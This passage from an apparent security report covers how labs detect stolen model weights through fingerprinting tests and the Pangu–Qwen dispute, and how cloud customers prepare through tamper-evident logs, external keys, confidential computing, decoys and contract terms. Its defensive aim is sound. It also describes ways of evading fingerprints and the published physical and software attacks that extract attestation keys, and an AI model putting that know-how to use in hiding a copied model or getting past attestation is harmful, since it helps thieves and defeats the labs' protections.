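Zhang and Goldstein replaced the table altogether by giving a model a new vocabulary, then retrained it. After 1.6 billion tokens their test found no significant match, but by 3.3 billion it found one with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. They acknowledge that some combinations of changes to the weights might still escape detection.

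These tests treat a distilled model as unrelated, because its weights are new. A company accused of theft that admitted to distillation but denied copying weights could therefore support its denial by letting a neutral examiner compare the two models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the US distillation accusations of September 2026 as groundless and called distillation a common practice.

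### Counting matching answers

Without the suspect's weights, the lab can ask both models the same questions and count how often they agree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use short random prompts and compare only the next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. With *T* prompts, the similarity is

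μ = (number of prompts on which the two models choose the same token) ÷ *T*.

No fixed value of μ proves a connection, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are certainly not its ancestors. They then use a z-test to check whether the suspect agrees with the lab's model significantly more often than with each control. They count the suspect as derived only if it passes every comparison, with the thresholds adjusted to keep the total risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

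Suppose the suspect agrees with the lab's model on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30 percent. The difference is about eight standard errors, and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵. With 31 and 30 percent, the p-value would be about 0.2, which is not statistically significant. But with 100,000 prompts, the same one-point difference would be highly significant.

This is also the method's main weakness. A low p-value shows that the suspect resembles the lab's model more than it resembles the controls, but shared training data could explain that just as well as theft could. In tests on more than 600 public models, asking more questions found more of the derived models but also produced more false accusations.

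| Prompts | Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters: accusations that were right | Derived models found | Models under 1 billion parameters: accusations that were right | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

In these tests the method had to pick the parent from a list. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all the accusations were right. Poor controls reduced accuracy much more. With only four controls chosen at random, 55 percent of accusations were right for the larger models and under 10 percent for the smaller, more varied ones. A lab that suspects that a coding model is a copy should use other coding models as controls.

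Nikolić and colleagues did not try their test against anyone trying to avoid detection, and their largest models were far smaller than a frontier lab's. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test in which the lab uses full access to its own model to design the questions and needs only text answers from the suspect model. This test also assumes that the suspect model's operator isn't filtering or altering the answers.

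### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rule out shared training data as an explanation. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their data, so another developer who trained on the same documents would almost certainly have used a different order.

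The lab sends the suspect model a sample of the lab's training text and records the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage. It then calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the lab's model was trained on the passages. If the suspect model is independent of the lab's training run, the expected correlation is zero. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the lab can reduce the noise by subtracting the results from a model it knows to be unrelated.

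The correlation in a real copy is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is only about one standard error from zero. Over a million passages, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, and the p-value is around 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. Three of the Pythia versions that the test largely missed were much worse than the original at predicting text. The test also showed that a Pythia model popular with researchers had probably been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

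Further training weakens the traces without necessarily removing them. For one OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers still got a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but they had to query 256 million tokens. An ordinary chat service might not allow that many queries, and many services don't reveal probabilities. The researchers still got low p-values when they roughly estimated the probabilities from text answers.

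Researchers also tried to identify a model from text it had already written, without querying it. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but the lab would have to retrain the last part of its own model several times for comparison. Fairly modest fine-tuning also defeated this second method.

A lab can use any of these tests only if it kept a record of its training order. It would also have to show outsiders some of that record to convince them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of just one part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A low p-value still may not prove that anyone copied the weights, because a distilled model learns from the original's answers, which might carry faint traces of the same order.

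### Questions with secret answers

A lab can also prepare for theft by training its model, before release or deployment, to give a particular answer to a question that nobody else would ask. If the answer is a random string of eight letters, an unrelated model has about a one in 200 billion chance of producing it, so asking that one question may be enough to show that a suspect model is a copy.

Occasionally a rare skill can help identify a copy, even though it wasn't added for that purpose. Zhang and Goldstein cite Llama3-V, which investigators linked to another model, MiniCPM, by asking it to read ancient Chinese inscriptions on oracle bones.

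Some planted marks survive further training much better than others. *DNF* (2026) compares several schemes after two rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each. The share of marks that still worked fell to zero for HashChain, which uses natural-sounding questions, but stayed at 100 percent for IF, which uses rare tokens. HashChain also largely failed when the researchers merged the marked model with another in roughly equal parts. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on either of two datasets, and that the marks also survived quantisation.

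The strange questions that survive best are also easier for a suspicious operator to recognise and block, so a missing mark doesn't rule out copying. The operator may also put its own instructions in front of every question, which is why *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) includes changed instructions in its tests.

Thieves can block a planted mark once they know its question. A lab that uses the mark in court reveals the question, so it needs several marks. The lab also has to show that it chose the question and answer before it examined the suspect model, which it could do by giving a third party a hash of both when it plants the mark.

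### Screening thousands of public models

A lab without a particular suspect might test every large model on a site such as Hugging Face. The more models it tests, the more will match by luck. The simplest correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of models tested, with a maximum of 1. For 10,000 models, the results are:

| p-value for one model | Unrelated models expected to match this well | Corrected p-value |
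|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A p-value of 0.0001 is strong evidence against a single suspect the lab already had reason to test. But if the lab screens 10,000 unrelated models, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will have a p-value that low.

Correcting for the number of models tested hardly affects the comparison of weights, where a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ becomes 10⁻²⁹⁶ after 10,000 tests. It matters much more for tests that rely only on a model's answers to questions. The 5 percent risk that Nikolić and colleagues allow for each suspect could mean up to 500 false accusations in 10,000 tests, before counting any that result from shared training data. A lab could screen all the models with a short test, then retest the few that match using new questions. If it relies only on the second result, it needs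 to correct only for the number of models it retested.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the dispute was about credit and honesty rather than a break-in. Huawei had published Pangu's weights too, so outsiders could compare the two models' weights directly.

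Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the weights vary in four types of matrix in each layer, giving each model four curves with one number per layer. They then calculated the correlation between the curves for each pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen to make Pangu. Upcycling means copying parts of an ordinary model to start a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each token.

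Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied this within days. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

Some evidence supports the accusation. Models known to be related, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled, also produced similar curves. Pangu and Qwen matched in a second group of matrices as well. In Zhang and Goldstein's later comparison, the group's method detected 99 percent of related models at a one percent false-alarm rate.

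But a correlation between two curves with a few dozen points each is much weaker evidence than a match between thousands of hidden units. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, which makes the curves smooth, and two smooth curves can agree closely by chance. Different models within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, not far below the figure for Pangu. The paper also contains careless errors. It gives Huawei's reported training total for Pangu as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another, and it credits an earlier fingerprinting method, ProFLingo, to the wrong researchers. These mistakes don't change the correlations, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

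Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their tests and listed it among "models of unclear origin". They say their method can provide evidence of copying but is not designed to accuse anyone. Huawei could strengthen its denial by letting an outside examiner inspect the earliest checkpoints from Pangu's training, which should show whether the model started from random numbers.

### What a match leaves open

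Even a conclusive match doesn't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent and its copy from two models with a common ancestor. The leaked miqu model, for example, matches Meta's Llama 2. A lab that built its model on an open one has to rule out that the suspect's developer started from the same open model.

A match also doesn't show when the weights were stolen. If the suspect model matches one checkpoint better than any other, the theft can't have happened before the lab saved that checkpoint, but it could have happened any time afterwards. To narrow down the date, the lab needs its access logs, which it may have deleted by the time the suspect model appears.

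Tracing where the weights came from is just as hard. Every inference server running a model normally holds the same weights, so a copy from one cloud provider looks the same as a copy from another or a researcher's laptop. A lab could plant a different mark in the copy it gives each provider or customer. The mark would identify whose copy leaked, but not whether an employee, an intruder or somebody at the provider took it.

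All these tests need a suspect model, or at least some of its output, so none of them can detect stolen weights that a government runs in secret.

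## What can a customer arrange before a breach?

A lab needs old access logs to work out when a theft happened and an alarm to notice the theft at all, and it has to arrange both before the breach. Each of the main measures closes a different gap.

| Measure | Gap it closes | Main cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data events for weight storage | Unrecorded reads through the lab's account | Often under $100 a month | Reads from a shared file system or the provider's hardware |
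| Separate log account and signed digests | Intruders who delete or edit logs | A second copy of the logs, and regular checks | Events that nobody logged |
| Records of access by the provider's staff | Staff who open the lab's data with official tools | Time to review entries and requests | Exempt access, and intruders who avoid those tools |
| Keys held outside the provider | Theft of stored copies | A key service that has to stay available | Copying after decryption |
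| Attestation and encrypted memory | A hypervisor or administrator that reads memory | About 1–3% of inference capacity, more for training | Physical attacks and flaws in the lab's own software |
| Decoys | Intruders whose activity looks normal | Little, apart from false alarms | Thieves who never touch a decoy |
| Negotiated contract terms | Providers that may stay silent | Bargaining power | Breaches the provider misses |

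### Protecting the logs

The cheapest measure is to turn on logging of data events for every bucket that holds weights, including buckets that staff create later. But an intruder with administrator rights may try to delete the log entries.

A lab can protect its logs by sending them to a separate account with its own administrators. The main account should be able to add log files there but not remove them. This works only if the two accounts have different logins, since a thief who steals a password that works for both can still delete the logs.

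AWS also offers signed digests, which reveal later changes to CloudTrail's log files. *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, from AWS, explains that CloudTrail creates an hourly digest file listing the log files delivered in the past hour, with a hash of each. AWS signs the digest with a private key, and the customer can check the signature with the matching public key. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one.

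A toy version shows what the chain can detect. Let *xᵢ* be a number calculated from the log for hour *i*, and let the digest be

*dᵢ* = the remainder when 7*dᵢ₋₁* + *xᵢ* is divided by 101,

starting from *d*₀ = 1. Suppose the logs for three hours give 12, 40 and 25, and the second includes a thief's read of a checkpoint.

| Hour | Complete logs | Thief deletes hour 2 and rejoins the chain | Nobody ever logs the read |
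|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 12, digest 19 | *x* = 12, digest 19 | *x* = 12, digest 19 |
| 2 | *x* = 40, digest 72 | Missing | *x* = 38, digest 70 |
| 3 | *x* = 25, digest 24 | *x* = 25, digest 57 | *x* = 25, digest 10 |

If a thief deletes the second hour of the log, the third digest would have to be 57 for the log to pass the check, but AWS signed 24. The thief can't sign 57 without AWS's private key, so the log fails the check.

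In the last column, the thief read the checkpoint directly from the provider's hardware, and the second log never contained an entry for that read. That log gives 38, and AWS signs the digests 70 and 10. Every check succeeds because the digests match the logs that AWS wrote, and the lab has no other chain to compare them with.

AWS delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. This helps a customer tell an hour with no logged activity from one whose digest is missing, though reads may go unlogged if data events are off. When somebody stops logging or turns off validation, AWS stops making digests and later starts a new chain. AWS's checking tool reports any period it can't validate, but the cause may be innocent, such as wrong permissions on the bucket.

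Digests can't restore a deleted log, and AWS delivers them to the same bucket as the logs, so a lab needs the separate account as well. Someone also has to run the check, because switching on validation only makes AWS deliver the digest files. If the lab moves its logs elsewhere, it needs its own tool to check them.

In *SecLaaS*, Zawoad and colleagues (2013) designed a system where the provider keeps customers' activity logs with cryptographic proofs, so that others can detect later changes to the logs. They ran it on OpenStack and found it practical, but it has the same limit as the toy chain.

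### Records of access by the provider's staff

Google's Access Transparency logs record what Google's staff do with a customer's data. The sample log in Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* shows that an engineer whose office is in the US read a stored file while in Canada, and it gives a support case number as the reason. Google now turns these logs on by default for every organisation. The logs also cover Google's AI support agents, but don't record their location.

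Customers can't always verify the stated reason. For example, Google doesn't share its ticket numbers for internal troubleshooting. An entry may also mean only that an employee had permission to read the data, not that they read it.

Google Cloud lists more than 100 supported services, including virtual machines, storage, a shared file system and Google's own AI chips. But on Vertex AI, Google's managed AI platform, Google Cloud does not log all staff access when a customer uses its own container to serve a model it trained.

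Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* also lists some general exceptions. Google leaves out of the logs any access that the law forbids it to disclose, access that doesn't target customer data, and access by its standard automated systems. Several people must review the code for those systems, but if a malicious change passed review, the customer might see no log entry for what it did.

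With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft asks the customer for permission when an engineer can't solve a problem with standard tools and needs to see the customer's data. Microsoft emails the customer's approvers, who have four days to approve or deny the request before it expires. Microsoft records the requests and answers in the customer's logs. Lockbox covers about 40 Azure services, including virtual machines and storage, but the customer must have a support plan and turn Lockbox on.

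Microsoft doesn't send a Lockbox request in an emergency, which can include investigating a security incident. It also doesn't send one for a legal demand, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic. The security exception makes sense, because one slow customer shouldn't hold up the search for an intruder. But it means a customer may see nothing in Lockbox while Microsoft's staff examine its data after a breach.

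Amazon relies more on keeping its staff out. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, says the AWS Nitro System, which runs Amazon's virtual machines, is designed to prevent operator access entirely. It also says that a third party has checked this.

Google offers an approval feature as well. Like CoreWeave's, these systems reveal nothing about an intruder who bypasses the staff's normal tools.

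### Keys held outside the provider

Encryption can make a stolen checkpoint useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. Usually the lab encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that data key with a second key that never leaves a key management service. To load the model, an inference server sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts and returns it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run this service:

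- In the lab's account with the same cloud provider. This is the most convenient, but an intruder with administrator rights could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights.
- On a machine the lab controls, perhaps with a different provider. A stolen cloud account is then not enough, but the lab has to build and secure the service itself.
- Inside the protected environment that runs the model. The key never leaves that environment, as RAND's two highest security levels require. This is harder to build, because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

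The second option makes theft easier to detect because every request for a key reaches a machine outside the provider, where the lab can keep a log that an intruder in the provider's systems can't alter. If 100 groups of inference servers each load the model once a day, the lab expects about 100 requests a day. An extra request at 3am, when no server has restarted, is much easier to notice than one extra read among millions. For very sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

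Google can also tell the customer why it is requesting a key, through a feature called Key Access Justifications, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*.

Key requests provide no evidence of what happens after the server receives the data key. The weights are then readable in its memory, and someone can copy them from there without making another request. A busy inference server may run for weeks after a single request. The lab also takes on a new risk of outages, because its servers can't load the model while the key service is down.

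### Attestation and encrypted memory

Confidential computing protects the weights after decryption. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have, and attestation lets the lab check the machine before sending it anything secret. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe similar procedures:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and decides which software may decrypt them.
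2. The provider starts that software in a confidential virtual machine. The hardware calculates hashes of what it loads, called measurements.
3. The hardware signs a report with the measurements and a temporary public key. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
4. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the approved software.
5. If they do, the service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the virtual machine.
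6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

An administrator on the host can still switch the machine off, but can't read the weights with the usual tools. Customer logs can't record that kind of access, so it has to be blocked in advance.

The slowdown from confidential computing is now fairly small for inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without this protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, and training on all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent. With bad settings, inference lost 30 to 40 percent.

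Those losses would cost a lab that rents 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each roughly $15,000 to $44,000 a month for inference and $146,000 to $190,000 a month for training. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing. They tested one server, so a large cluster may behave differently. They measured speed and did not test whether the protection works.

Some developers already sell protected inference. According to its *Security Model*, Cohere offers a service that uses confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's GPU protection. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists confidential computing for model weights as something the field needs to implement.

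Attestation identifies the software that started, but the lab still has to make sure this software is safe. If the approved inference program has a flaw, an intruder can exploit it inside the protected machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes this case, along with a compromised key-service administrator, side channels and physical attacks.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on this hardware could be cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used this to build a dictionary of encrypted values. They then recognised values from the dictionary as the processor signed a report, and worked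 out the secret signing key.

Researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign false reports for software that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine that configures it. A compromised processor can therefore undermine the GPU too.

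This affects a lab even if its provider guards every building well, because a thief could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use a forged report to request the data key from the lab's key service. That request might look like one from a genuine inference server.

A lab can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that it knows are in guarded data centres. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The key service would check this certificate as well as the hardware's report. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers cloud providers keys that link a report to the provider.

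None of these schemes stops an employee or intruder who can physically reach a server in the data centre. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says it treats such physical attacks as out of scope. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that this technology is supposed to resist physical access. A lab that rents from a provider therefore still has to trust whoever can open the server. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has said it can't fix current processors' memory encryption with an update.

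*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, requiring no physical access, that extracts the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A lab could therefore refuse to release keys to that generation of processor, even when the machine reports that it is up to date.

### When encryption hinders the investigation

Memory encryption also hinders investigators. A provider that copies a confidential virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor normally gets only encrypted data, so introspection is much less useful. *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (Morbitzer, 2019) found that encryption made secrets harder to locate even on early AMD hardware, where an attacker could still extract readable memory.

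Protected environments also disable debugging tools, and Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's detailed GPU profiling turns off automatically. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the inference program, the lab may be unable to see from outside the environment what happened next.

The lab therefore has to build its monitoring into the approved software. That software could log every program that starts and every connection the machine opens, and send the log to the separate log account. A memory-capture tool is harder to justify, because it can copy the weights along with the rest of the machine's memory. If the lab includes one, it could require two people to approve each use and encrypt the captured memory so that only a separate investigation machine can decrypt it.

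### Decoys

Decoys work like the canary tokens that Dragos put in its prompts. A lab might create a key with no permissions, leave it in a settings file on an inference server, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. It could also put a large file of random numbers with a tempting name beside its checkpoints and log every read.

A customer can store a decoy checkpoint that its servers never read, so a single read of it is enough to start an investigation. An extra read of the real checkpoint is hard to distinguish from the servers' own reads.

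Decoys can also provide evidence about layers the customer can't inspect. Suppose the lab puts a different false key on each server's disk and in each backup. If someone tries the key from server 12, they have probably seen the contents of that server's disk. If the lab then finds no sign of an intruder in the server or in its own account, it has a reason to ask the provider about the host and the storage system. It should save the provider's answer, because the alarm alone doesn't show how the key got out.

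A decoy costs almost nothing to create, but backup programs and malware scanners may read it and set off false alarms. The lab can exempt those programs, but it may then miss an intruder who has taken over one of them. Experienced thieves may also recognise some decoys, or go straight to the weights.

### Terms to negotiate

Standard contracts leave gaps that technical measures can't fill. The most useful change would be to require the provider to report any breach of a host, hypervisor or storage system that held the lab's weights, even if the breach involved no personal data and the provider can't show that the intruder read anything.

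The time limit for notifying a customer should start early. Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* promises notice of a breach of the customer's data within 72 hours of "incident declaration", but Microsoft decides when to declare an incident. A lab could ask for a short warning within a day of any credible sign that somebody else controlled one of its hosts, followed by a fuller notice.

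To keep this promise, the provider has to know which hosts held the weights. Because virtual machines can move between hosts, the contract should require a record of each machine's location. Even hourly entries of 100 bytes for 1,000 machines would take up less than a gigabyte a year.

The contract should also require the provider to save relevant logs at the first alert, before it has decided whether to notify anyone, so that the logs don't expire while it decides. If the lab rents through a reseller, it needs the reseller to get the same promise from each company behind it.

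The lab should also ask for more than a summary. It should ask for raw records, such as host logs, network flow records and copies of affected disks. Other tenants' privacy will limit what the provider can share, so a reasonable compromise is to let an independent examiner inspect the full records and give the lab the parts that concern it.

A right to audit would let the lab check before a breach whether these records exist. A provider may offer its SOC 2 report instead, which is cheaper for both sides but may not cover the logs the lab cares about. The lab could ask for less than a full inspection, such as a yearly demonstration that the provider can retrieve a named host's records from 60 days earlier.

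### Who can get these terms

The largest labs are in the best position to negotiate because they commit to huge amounts of computing and can divide it among several providers. A specialist GPU cloud may depend on one such lab for much of its income, and may build a data centre to that lab's requirements.

Governments and banks also have some power over their suppliers, because the law can require those suppliers to accept certain conditions. DORA, for example, gives EU financial firms rights to inspect and audit suppliers that support their critical functions. A lab that sells to banks can tell its cloud provider that it needs similar rights to win that business.

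A small lab that rents 64 GPUs for about $93,000 a month is unlikely to persuade Amazon to change its contract. Amazon has a fair reason to refuse, since its staff would have to remember what they had promised each customer during an emergency. Small labs can still compare providers' standard terms and favor those that promise notice of a breach affecting any customer data. They may have a better chance of negotiating with a smaller GPU cloud that wants their business, especially if they ask before moving their data there.

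The main benefit of these contract terms is information. Even a good contract can't ensure that a provider detects an intruder. It may not compensate the lab for its loss either, because cloud contracts often limit damages to an amount based on the customer's fees, which could be far less than the model is worth.

### Rehearsing a theft

A lab can test its preparations by staging a theft. It creates a file of random numbers as large as a real checkpoint, and a tester copies it out with an ordinary employee's login. The security team then checks which logs recorded the copying, how long the alarm took to go off, and whether the log entries show how much data left. The tester can repeat this from a shared file system, a disk snapshot and an inference server.

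If the alarm takes 40 minutes to go off, an attacker sending data faster than about 3.3 gigabits per second could copy a one-terabyte model before the alarm sounds. To prevent this, the lab needs a faster alarm or a lower limit on outbound traffic.

The investigators should practise too. They can take a snapshot, copy it to the separate account with a usable key, validate the previous month's logs, and ask the provider for a harmless record from its own systems. The last step may be the most revealing, because it shows whether the provider's staff know where the record is and how long they take to find it. The lab should also send a test message to the address it gave the provider for security notices and see whether anyone answers.

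A customer can ask the provider to join a tabletop exercise, in which both teams describe what they would do, whom they would call, and which logs they would save if they found an intruder on a host that held the weights. The customer would need permission to stage a real break-in on the provider's hosts.
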